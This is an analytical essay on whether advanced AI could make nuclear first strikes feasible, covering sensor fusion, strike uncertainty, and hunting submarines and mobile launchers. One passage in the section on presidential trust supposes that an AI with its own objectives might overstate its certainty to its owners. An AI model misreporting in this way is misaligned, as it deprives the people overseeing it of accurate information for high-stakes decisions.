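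Fearon argues that even if AGI perfected missile defence, a nuclear state could still deliver bombs without missiles. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, so a nuclear state could hide small devices inside its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon says only "That would really be something" about the possibility that AGI could analyse intelligence well enough to catch every smuggler.

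The joke is fair, because most of the defender's moves use things that states or criminals already know how to do, such as disconnecting a network or smuggling a crate, while each of the attacker's moves is a new assumption with no account of how it would work. But Fearon makes assumptions too. He is guessing about engineering when he says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make the radio links to nuclear forces impenetrable, perhaps by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He also has no defence against mind control, and he makes an explicit exception for it when he concludes that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability.

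He also argues that anyone who really believed AGI might do whatever physics allows should want to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would, in his view, make little sense, because no system of accountability could make even one's own government safe to trust with such powers. This argument is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, than for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who already expect sabotage.

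### Fearon's bounds

Fearon proposes some limits on what anyone may assume about AGI, while accepting that they can't be tight. The firmest is physical law. For example, he says AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel. That is safe to assume, but physical law rules out almost nothing that AI strategists propose, because better sonar, small drones and large numbers of interceptors all obey known physics. Fearon wonders whether a perfect missile defence is compatible with physics and engineering, but he doesn't show that it isn't.

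Randomisation is more useful to the defender. Fearon imagines a general in a private room who flips a coin to choose between several lines of attack. AGI can't anticipate the choice, at least until the general sends the order. Classical mechanics makes a coin flip predictable in principle, but only with detailed information about the flip that AGI wouldn't have.

Random choice can also protect weapons. If each of ten launchers has four hiding places and picks one at random, the chance of guessing all ten correctly is about one in a million (1 in 4^10), and no amount of intelligence improves it. But randomness only protects against prediction. An attacker could still track the launchers to their hiding places by satellite, or hit all 40 places if it had 40 warheads to spare.

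The broadest limit Fearon proposes is that AGI will not be able to predict particular events that result from complex processes, such as whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028. The prediction would require too much information, and the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, makes a related argument based on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny uncertainties until no forecast is reliable.

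This limit on prediction protects a nuclear force less than it seems to, because it affects long-range forecasts most. In 2025, Fearon asked whether AGI could predict if it would be raining in Beijing on 5 May 2026. It probably could not, but a forecaster looking at the clouds on 4 May had a decent chance. An attacker wants to know where the launchers are now and where they will be in half an hour, which is more like predicting the next day's rain. Fearon's argument is stronger when he applies the limit to the whole operation, which has thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse.

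He also points to limits on how groups make decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual preferences into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so even a superintelligence couldn't find such a rule. But one of those conditions is that no single person dictates the result, and a military carrying out one leader's plan doesn't need to meet it. The theorem therefore does little to limit how dangerous one government could be with AGI, although it does limit how fairly a society could use it.

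People who take rapid AI progress seriously also accept that a superintelligence would have limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models how such progress might unfold, says that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It adds that progress might stall much earlier because of the hardware, the type of algorithm or the AI that started the process. A reply to *superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that an AI could fall well short of omniscience and still be far more capable than humans. The question is whether any of these limits makes a disarming strike impossible.

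### Geist's claim about sensor fusion

In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist tries to identify a limit on what a superintelligence could do with sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors, such as radar satellites, underwater microphones and radio intercepts, into one picture of what is where. An attacker would need this picture to hit every weapon at once.

Descriptions of Geist's claim vary in strength. Fearon reports in one footnote that, according to Geist, results in computer science make it certain that AGI cannot solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a splendid first strike. In another footnote, he says the problem "may be" intractable, even for quantum computers. Herbert Lin of Stanford University reviewed the book for the Arms Control Association in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). He quotes Geist as writing that computers "cannot be counted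 upon to" lift the fog of war, which is a weaker claim than certain failure and easier to defend.

One of Geist's arguments is that the data may be wrong. Sensors malfunction, enemy agents plant disinformation, and, in one of his examples, the meteorologist may be drunk. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to discount. Lin explains that more data can't supply this theory, because the new data would be just as uncertain.

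Computing power can't make up for data that don't distinguish between hypotheses. The odds of a hypothesis after a new observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a launcher is in one of two sheds, and every sensor reading is equally likely whichever shed it is in. The multiplier is 1, so the readings don't change the odds, however powerful the computer is.

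Geist's other reason is computational intractability. A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no feasible computer could finish a large case in useful time. Suppose a satellite photographs three identical launchers, then photographs them again after they have moved. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the launchers in the first image with those in the second. For ten launchers there are about 3.6 million ways, and for n launchers there are n! (n factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n).

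A computer that checked a billion billion matchings per second would need less than three seconds to try every way of matching 20 launchers between two satellite images. For 30 launchers, it would need about eight million years. Each further image multiplies the total by n!, where n is the number of launchers, so k images allow (n!)^(k−1) combinations. Errors also add possibilities. If the satellite may miss launchers and register false alarms, three dots in each of two images allow 34 matchings instead of 6.

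More data can rule out false pictures of the battlefield but also make the true one harder to compute. As Lin describes Geist's view, demand for computing grows faster than anyone can supply it, which would explain why new military computers keep falling short of expectations. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and specialists still disagree about whether this is possible for mobile launchers.

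In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (RAND, 2025), Geist and Alvin Moon set out a framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI, considering those from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Strategists could use such limits as fixed rules in Fearon's game, checking whether a proposed capability is possible before arguing about how to defend against it. The subtitle calls the framework preliminary, though, and to argue from a general limit on computers that submarines can stay hidden, strategists would also have to show that finding them requires solving a problem the limit applies to.

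### Hard problems with easy cases

Counting the possible matchings exaggerates the difficulty, because a computer doesn't have to check them one by one. If it can score each pairing of dots separately, standard methods will find the best overall matching between two images of n launchers in roughly n³ steps, or about a million steps for 100 launchers. Matching three or more images jointly is hard. No known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

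"In every such case" is an important qualification. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post that sees little practical use for complexity theory, points out that the theory's results mainly concern methods that work on arbitrary instances of a problem. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern adds that arguments from complexity ignore extra computing resources and the value of small advantages. Lin, who admires Geist's book, says the intractability result holds only for the worst possible battlefield, which a commander may never face.

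An ordinary case, such as tracking mobile launchers, can be much easier. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers at most 10 kilometres in ten minutes. Suppose 20 launchers are spread over five areas, four in each, and the areas are more than 10 kilometres apart. If a satellite network images them every ten minutes, no launcher can move from one area to another between images. The network then has 24 matchings to check in each area, or 120 altogether, instead of 2.4 billion billion. More frequent imaging makes the computing easier in this case because the launchers can't travel as far between images.

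A surprise attack in peacetime would shrink the problem further. Pimpale argues that the attacker would then know where nearly everything was except for a handful of submarines at sea. With five submarines, there are only 120 ways to match one set of detections to another. Detecting the submarines at all is the difficult part, and that depends more on sensors and physics than on computing.

Geist has a good answer to the point about worst cases, which is that a nuclear state is trying to create them. It can move launchers between satellite passes, crowd them together or surround them with decoys. According to Insight Turkey's review of his book, he proposes "fog-of-war machines" that use AI for deception, including faked signals and false radar returns. Lin adds that the defender usually knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks.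 It would therefore be wrong to dismiss complexity theory as irrelevant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly defends studying how algorithms behave as their inputs grow without limit as very useful, even though every real input is finite. But a confusing battlefield isn't necessarily an intractable one, and trucks can still move only as fast as their engines and the roads allow.

Attackers could also accept approximate answers, which often take far less computing. Lin explains that some methods guarantee, for example, an answer within a factor of two of the best possible one. Such a guarantee is less useful for planning a nuclear strike than for planning delivery routes, because it applies to the answer's overall score, not to the number of launchers located correctly. Even an attacker that located 95 out of 100 launchers would leave five able to fire. It could cover some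 of its errors by bombarding larger areas, if it had enough warheads. The guarantee also depends on simplifying assumptions about the problem, which the defender has every reason to make false.

Winter-Levy shares Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes, but when he mentioned Geist's argument to 80,000 Hours, he said he didn't know if he would go that far. His caution seems right, because complexity theory alone doesn't make a disarming strike impossible. Geist's stronger point is about missing and false information, which faster computers can't fix. Better sensors might, so the answer still depends on the contest between hiding weapons and finding them. Geist also argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence without making retaliatory forces vulnerable, and that argument doesn't require disarming strikes to be impossible.

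### Inventions nobody has thought of

AI strategists can reply that these arguments concern only known methods. Aschenbrenner allows for new science, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include "unknown unknowns" in their list. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent entirely new ways to find submarines, but sets them aside because they are so hard to think through now. The reply has some force, since a strategist in 1930 who refused to consider any weapon he couldn't explain would have missed the atomic bomb. Fearon's bounds don't exclude a new method of detection, and "not likely" allows for one.

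But unforeseen inventions could help the defender too. A state with the only superintelligence would presumably produce more of them, but it would need enough to counter every part of a rival's arsenal, while the rival would need only one that kept some weapons usable. It also seems hard to estimate the probability of an invention that nobody can describe. The reply therefore supports the claim that superintelligence might disarm a rival, but not Aschenbrenner's claim that this "seems likely".

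The burden of proof depends on the decision a government faces. Winter-Levy puts it entirely on a president considering a strike, who would need to be close to 100 per cent certain. A 5 per cent chance that AI had made a disarming strike possible would be useless to that president, but it would give the other government an excellent reason to spend money protecting its weapons, because the precautions are worth having even if the threat never appears. People who recommend arms racing or attacks on data centres need to show more than a possibility, because those policies are much more expensive and dangerous than precautions.

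Assuming that a superintelligence could do anything physics allows also causes trouble for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose argument depends only on governments being afraid. A government that fears a particular capability, such as tracking submarines by their wakes, can look for evidence of it and change how its submarines operate. If it fears anything physics allows, better submarines won't reassure it, because it will assume its rival has a better sensor. Inspecting the rival's data centres won't help either, because it will assume there is a hidden one. It would have a reason for sabotage whatever its rival built or agreed not to build.

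## Could an attacker ever be confident enough to strike?

Even if a state built sensors and weapons good enough to destroy a rival's entire nuclear force, its leaders would want to know that they were good enough before using them. The attacker may not know a strike's true chance of success. A careful government would not attack if the chance were 99 per cent but nobody could establish that. If the true chance were 60 per cent and overconfident advisers reported 99, the government might start a nuclear war by mistake.

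Fearon doubts that a strike would work, and he also argues that the attacker could not know the strike's chances of success. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he writes that he can't see how AGI could "reliably estimate a probability of success" for an operation that has thousands of uncertain steps and can't be tested in the real world.

### An operation nobody can rehearse

Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can find and fix errors. A disarming strike happens once, against a target that exists nowhere else. Fearon allows that the attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures. But he doesn't think automation would solve the problem, because machines that replaced people would add a great deal of hardware and software that could fail.

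Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker can't rehearse a cyberattack on the rival's real nuclear command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a disarming strike. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as good as its knowledge of a highly secret system. The malware would probably also need continuous access to the real network, so the attacker would risk discovery for as long as it waited to strike.

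Strategists were making this objection long before the AI debate. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) argued that because of these uncertainties, people were exaggerating the vulnerability of America's land-based missiles. That same year, according to Pimpale, a secret American government study found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Nobody could rehearse such an attack to check whether the assumptions were too generous.

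### Why 99 per cent isn't enough

Suppose a rival has 110 targets, say 100 launchers and ten submarines, and an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^110, or about 33 per cent. On average 1.1 targets survive, and there is a 30 per cent chance that two or more do. For a 95 per cent chance of total success, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.9995 per target (0.95^(1/110)), which means cutting its failure rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,100.

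Larger forces are even harder to destroy completely. If an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 1,398 silos, it would leave about 14 intact, and the chance of destroying every silo would be less than one in a million.

Those figures assume that each failure has its own cause. But there may also be a hidden fault that affects the whole operation, such as a wrong assumption about the rival's decoys or a timing error in the software that coordinates the attack. If a fault of this kind exists with probability q and always ruins the strike, the chance of total success against N targets is (1 − q) × p^N, where p is the probability of destroying each target when there is no shared fault. It can't exceed 1 − q, however good the weapons are. For 110 targets and a q of 10 per cent, the results are:

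| Chance of destroying each target (p) | Chance of destroying all 110 without a shared fault | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.9995 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

Better weapons can't get the attacker past 90 per cent. To do better, the attacker has to find the fault, which may appear only when the whole operation runs against a real enemy. The enemy may even have planted it. Fearon expects cyber operations to weaken confidence in almost any complex military operation, because a commander whose equipment fails can't tell sabotage from an ordinary defect. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had similar abilities.

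A government planning a disarming strike has no past successes to judge by. If it knew nothing else about the operation, it would need 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that such an operation succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

An attacker's analysts could still estimate the chance of success. Suppose they think their model of the strike has an 80 per cent chance of being right. They put the strike's chance of success at 95 per cent if the model is right and 30 per cent if it is badly wrong. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82 per cent. If they trust the model only 50 per cent, the estimate drops to about 63 per cent. Fearon's objection therefore can't be that no estimate is possible, but the estimate depends heavily on how much the analysts trust their model, and they can't determine by experiment how much to trust it.

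### Would a president believe it?

Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. She asks whether he would accept this without question and, if he did, whether he would be certain enough to attempt a disarming strike. She finds such a claim hard to imagine, because the system would also have to establish with 100 per cent certainty that it had overcome every countermeasure.

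Officials have doubted much simpler intelligence. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air. Modern War Institute recounts that some senior people in Washington still didn't believe, or didn't want to believe, that America had lost its monopoly until they saw corroborating evidence. The president in Lalwani's example would also have to trust the system advising him. Modern War Institute points out that nuclear weapons never raised a problem like AI alignment, which means keeping a superintelligent system's values and actions compatible with its owner's objectives. An AI with its own objectives might have a reason to overstate its certainty.

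Lalwani goes slightly too far, though, when she says these capabilities can't be tested in advance. The president could ask the system where one Chinese submarine was and send an aircraft or another submarine to check. If the system was right 100 times in a row, he would have good reason to be impressed.

But the attacker still wouldn't know whether the system had found every launcher. Checking the reported positions shows whether launchers are where the system says they are, but it can't reveal one the system has missed, because nobody knows where to look. To know whether any were missing, the attacker would need an independent count of the rival's weapons, which the rival has a strong incentive to falsify. China could also keep its best decoys in storage until a war, so the system would have had no experience with them.

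### Simulations and tests of the parts

An AI strategist could reply that a superintelligence would simulate the strike well enough to make a rehearsal unnecessary. It might test plans against millions of possible versions of the rival's forces and keep only one that worked against nearly all of them. This would improve on the exchange models of 2006. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve simulations, but he thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether the new predictions were better or "highly misleading". Running millions of simulations would not correct a mistake they all shared, such as one about how Russian submarines receive their orders.

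Simulations are most trustworthy when people can check them against real events. The United States has relied on them to maintain its nuclear warheads since it stopped explosive testing in 1992, but its scientists can compare their models with data from about a thousand earlier tests. No such data exist for disarming strikes. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current modelling or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. Future models may be better, but an attacker would be modelling a rival's system, which it knows much less about than the rival does.

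Another possible reply is that the attacker could test the parts separately, by firing missiles at practice targets, following the rival's submarines for months and trying out its cyber tools on its own networks. Leaders have acted on this sort of evidence before. The United States had never exploded a bomb of the design it dropped on Hiroshima, because its scientists were confident in the physics and in their tests of the components. But a rival, unlike uranium, can change its behaviour to defeat an attack, and a failure over Hiroshima would not have brought nuclear retaliation on American cities. The attacker would also need more than 6,000 trials, all successful, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the standard of failing against fewer than one target in 2,100.

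AI strategists do not seem to have published either reply to this objection. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, comes closest when he discusses the price of star trackers, which satellites use to measure their orientation. Much of that price pays for research and qualification testing, and he expects AI to make both cheaper, which would help an attacker test components. He doesn't discuss how anyone would test or rehearse the strike itself. In his longer post, Pimpale notes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because people could run experiments only so fast. An attacker could run the most important experiment for a disarming strike only by starting the war.

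### Backups for the attacker

AI strategists have argued that missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Pimpale repeats this redundancy argument in his 2026 article, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly says that defences would only have to be good enough to "mop up" the surviving missiles.

Missile defence helps the attacker a great deal when failures are independent. Suppose each surviving target in the example fires one warhead, and the attacker's defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The probability that a given target leads to a nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 33 to 90 per cent. A critic who insists on a probability of 0.9995 per target is therefore demanding more than an attacker with a working missile defence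 needs.

Missile defence is less useful as a backup if it fails for the same reason as the system it supports. If one AI designed both the sensors and the interceptors, a mistake about the rival's decoys could make both fail. The attacker could reduce this risk by giving the two jobs to separate teams, with separately trained AI systems and different sensors. But Fearon points out that nobody can test a missile defence at full scale either, so it might have its own hidden fault.

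*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes most of the objection. It argues that a state with a large technological lead could carry out a disarming strike, but not with enough certainty "to justify the risk of a proactive first strike". It considers success plausible if the attacker also has missile defence, but still predicts that the United States would be too uncertain to attack China, and that China would use the time to protect its forces. According to the essay, a nuclear state with no AI of its own would also gain time, but would have no way to use it and would eventually lose its power.

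### Leaders who would gamble

A leader who fears the future might not demand near certainty of success. Let L be the loss from a failed strike, W the loss the leader expects from not striking, and p the probability that the whole strike succeeds. If a successful strike had no downside, attacking would look better than waiting whenever (1 − p) × L is less than W, so p must exceed 1 − W/L. If waiting seems 1 per cent as bad as a failed strike, the leader needs more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If it seems half as bad, anything over 50 per cent is enough. Even a successful strike would have serious downsides, which raise these thresholds, but the thresholds still depend on how bad waiting looks.

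Parts of this argument have been published. In the comments beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author says that actors who tolerate risk, or can rebuild after heavy damage, need a smaller lead before they are willing to strike. The author expects an authoritarian government to have fewer qualms than a democratic one. Pimpale likewise suggests that authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb losses. Both mainly discuss tolerance for damage, but the essay also describes a country in the lead that fears losing its advantage. It says the United States would have been "dearly tempted" to strike before the Soviet Union diversified its forces if it had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s.

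This reply fits a state that expects to lose its lead in AI better than one whose lead is growing, which has little to lose by waiting. The state that is behind may be even more afraid, but it lacks the disarming weapons. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the RAND collection, warns that a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely and sees more danger in an intense crisis where each side fears that the other is about to attack.

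The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of whether a state would use a temporary advantage to strike. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. But the episode doesn't show that uncertainty about a disarming strike restrains leaders, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

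Winter-Levy also observes that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have very little idea what life would be like after a rival won the AI race. He thinks this makes the danger of a failed strike more vivid. But a government that came to believe that losing the race meant permanent subjugation would have a much larger W and would accept worse odds. Lalwani advises governments to be careful when they talk about the need to race or the importance of building a wonder weapon first, since such statements could make nuclear competition more dangerous.

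## Can submarines and mobile missiles stay hidden from advanced AI?

Even a leader willing to attack with a lower chance of success would have to find the rival's weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest to find, and against a rival that has both, the attacker would need one breakthrough to find the submarines and another to find the launchers. But a superintelligence that could design one of these search systems would be more likely to be able to design the other.

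### Listening for submarines

Tom Stefanick, a Brookings Institution fellow who published a book on hunting missile submarines in 1987, wrote the most detailed public study of whether submarines can stay hidden. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), he expects Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that chance affects every stage of the search, that defenders can add to the searchers' confusion, and that new undersea technology is easier to use near home than in a distant ocean.

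Seawater absorbs radar waves and light but carries low-frequency sound a long way. A hunter can listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller (passive sonar) or send out pulses of sound and wait for an echo (active sonar). The submarine can hear those pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo. Listening doesn't reveal the hunter, but modern submarines are so quiet that the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

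If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the detection range means picking out a sound a quarter as strong. The range depends just as much on background noise, which Stefanick reports can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer in the deep parts of the South China Sea. By this formula, that changes the range by a factor of ten. A much better algorithm could therefore increase the range by less than a change of season reduces it. Stefanick also cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between China's coastal seas and the Pacific. It estimated that an American listening array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed by a ship at 1 to 6 kilometres.

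The hunter also has to decide which faint sounds are submarines. A search system may test its data for a target a million times an hour. If it wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 tests, it produces 1,000 false contacts an hour. Engineers can reduce that to one an hour by making the system stricter, but it will then miss more real submarines.

AI might improve this trade-off by combining sensors. Winter-Levy described the optimists' case to 80,000 Hours: machine learning could merge sonar with magnetic readings, satellite radar, intercepted signals and reports from spies. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 tests, and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm about the same spot only once in a million. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time. Both must also be observing the same patch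 of sea, which is difficult when one has a range of a kilometre.

According to Stefanick, a tracking algorithm can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. He adds that nobody can state a general threshold, because it depends on the sensors, the water and the target. AI may still be able to track submarines, but defenders can make this harder with decoys, since each one pushes the hunter closer to the threshold.

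Winter-Levy mentions that an attacker could also hack the systems a state uses to track and communicate with its own submarines, which would avoid the need to find them by sound. A navy can protect itself by letting captains choose their own routes and keeping no record on shore of their exact positions, but it has to do so before anyone breaks in.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each hunter detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. The Americans already know which fifth of the area each target is in, and they assign two hunters to each target. If the targets stay still, the hunters need 63 days to find them all.

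Moving targets take longer to find because they can move into water the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found a given moving submarine after t days is 1 − e^(−t/63), which never reaches 100 per cent. Stefanick estimates that it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance. At that point, the chance of having found all five submarines is only 77 per cent (0.95^5). The example also assumes that there are no false alarms and that nobody tries to stop the hunters.

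An AI strategist could fairly reply that this assumes ten hunters with ordinary detection range. Search time falls in proportion as either the number of hunters or their range grows. A thousand hunters would need less than two days, and with ten times the range they would need about four hours. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a successful search, but it shows how much an attacker would have to build. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and about 50 in 2022. Each hunter would also have to keep following its target until the others had found theirs.

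### Magnets, satellites and drones

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some developers claim that quantum sensors could work at 6 kilometres. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so these sensors would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. Stefanick points out that decoys imitating a submarine's magnetic signature could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

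Satellites cover large areas of sea but detect little beneath the surface. A laser fired from orbit can penetrate the upper layers of water but not cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine's wake makes at the surface, best when the submarine is fast and shallow. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could detect them reliably without too many false alarms. He thinks the same radar, carried by aircraft, might be more useful for detecting the vessels hunting them, which may have to move quickly through shallow water.

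Underwater drones fit AI strategists' expectations better than the other options. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate drone swarms to find missile submarines and follow them on patrol. But small drones run out of energy, so they would have to take turns tracking a submarine. Stefanick assumes that each drone can signal over 10 kilometres and that the submarine patrols 10 million square kilometres. With one drone for every 100 square kilometres, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones in the water, plus many more in transit or under repair.

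He calls this impractical, which is true for an ordinary navy but less so if robot factories can build drones by the billion, as Aschenbrenner expects. Keeping the drones unnoticed would be harder than building them. Stefanick considers 10 kilometres a generous range for covert signalling, because the submarine could also hear a drone loud enough to be heard that far away. If drones could signal secretly over only one kilometre, the same grid would need 10 million of them. A rival would probably notice a fleet of that size long before it was complete and could start jamming or destroying it.

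An attacker might prefer to attach a beacon to each submarine in port, using the tiny sabotage drones that Aschenbrenner imagines. But the defender could also hear any beacon loud enough for the attacker to hear, and navies already have robots that inspect hulls.

### Protected waters

American missile submarines rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in bastions, which are seas near home that their own aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can protect, so a hunter that enters one becomes a target itself. If the defender's sensors tend to find hunters three times as fast as a hunter finds submarines, the hunter has a 75 per cent chance of being found before it finds a submarine (3/(3 + 1)). A submarine that is being trailed can also lead the hunter over a line of sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

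Bastions also suit decoys. Shallow water removes the high frequencies that help a listener tell one vessel from another, so a looped recording of a real submarine can be convincing from far away. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres, but outsiders can't confirm how well it works or whether it is in service.

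Keeping submarines in a bastion narrows the area an adversary has to search. The adversary may not need to search if it can follow a submarine from port. China has more to fear from this than the United States does, although outsiders disagree about how noisy Chinese submarines are. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's older Akula submarines. But a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. Cote (2019) warns against generalising about the survivability of submarines, because it depends on whose they are and who is looking for them.

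### Will the oceans become transparent?

Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, says that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are already eroding submarines' stealth. In March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* brought together Pranay Vaddi, who had run arms control policy at the White House, and Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on Russian and American nuclear weapons. They discussed, among other topics, whether future AI could make the oceans transparent and what that would mean for nuclear submarines. Vaddi recalled that most people in nuclear policy had not seen why AI would make such a big difference.

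Former officials' discussion of this possibility is not evidence that it is close. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed technologies that might reveal submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and he called the gain evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

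Sanchez and Stefanick agree, but neither forecast settles whether submarines could stay hidden from superintelligence. Stefanick expects sensors and data processing to improve at roughly the same pace in the United States, China and Russia, whereas AI strategists imagine one state far ahead of the rest. Without Stefanick's assumption, the case that submarines can stay hidden rests mostly on physics. Sound fades with distance, a submarine's magnetic signal fades even faster, and a slow, deep submarine barely disturbs the surface. A state with a monopoly on superintelligence would face the same limits, though it could put far more sensors in the water.

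### Following a truck

Mobile launchers lack the cover that the ocean gives submarines. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding them, because American satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably already collect more data than human analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can gather pictures of them, along with their weight and speed, to train an algorithm. According to pimpale, satellites and AI image analysis will probably locate most launchers even after they leave their garrisons. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* adds that radar satellites can detect objects through darkness and cloud while optical satellites identify what the radar has found, so a launcher has to hide from both.

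A picture of a mobile launcher shows only where it was when the picture was taken. After t hours, a launcher driving at v kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². After half an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, that circle has a radius of 30 kilometres and an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Suppose one nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. The attacker then needs at least 36 warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would take at least 3,600, more than the 2,890 that Lieber and Press modelled against all of Russia's long-range forces.

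If the attacker can cut the half hour to ten minutes, the circle shrinks to 314 square kilometres and the attacker needs only four warheads per launcher, or 400 altogether. The area depends on the square of both speed and time, so AI that made sightings more frequent would be very valuable to an attacker. If a launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker needs four times as many warheads.

A launcher can keep moving until the warhead lands, and a land-based missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, so perfect imagery alone would leave the attacker close to the 3,600 figure. The attacker would also need missiles based much closer to their targets, or warheads that it could redirect in flight. But the circle overstates how freely the launcher can move, because heavy trucks mostly need roads. If there is only one road, the truck can be anywhere along 60 kilometres of it, and six warheads would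 cover that stretch.

Gaps in coverage make the attacker's task harder. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, argues that other scholars have played down regular gaps of tens of minutes, each long enough for a launcher to move tens of kilometres unseen. Closing these gaps requires satellites that can track moving vehicles. At the Air & Space Forces Association's February 2026 panel, *Moving Target Indications from Space*, retired colonel Jennifer Reeves said space systems would soon support that mission "if all goes to plan".

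Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technical lead. In that war, despite an intense effort, the coalition had minimal success against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles (Atlantic Council, 2017). Satellites and algorithms have improved enormously since, so that failure doesn't predict the outcome of a hunt today. But the coalition also controlled the skies over Iraq, and an attacker could not count on doing the same over Russia or China.

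### Netting, decoys and faster trucks

Thomas MacDonald, the specialist Lalwani and Winter-Levy rely on, thinks most scholars underestimate how hard launchers are to track because they assume that states operate them badly. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argues that simple changes in operation can keep launchers survivable today. He expects technical countermeasures, some already in service, to do the same into the near future. Citing a later study by MacDonald, Lalwani lists netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites to create gaps in their coverage. Winter-Levy adds that a state could make its launchers drive faster, and stresses that many of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

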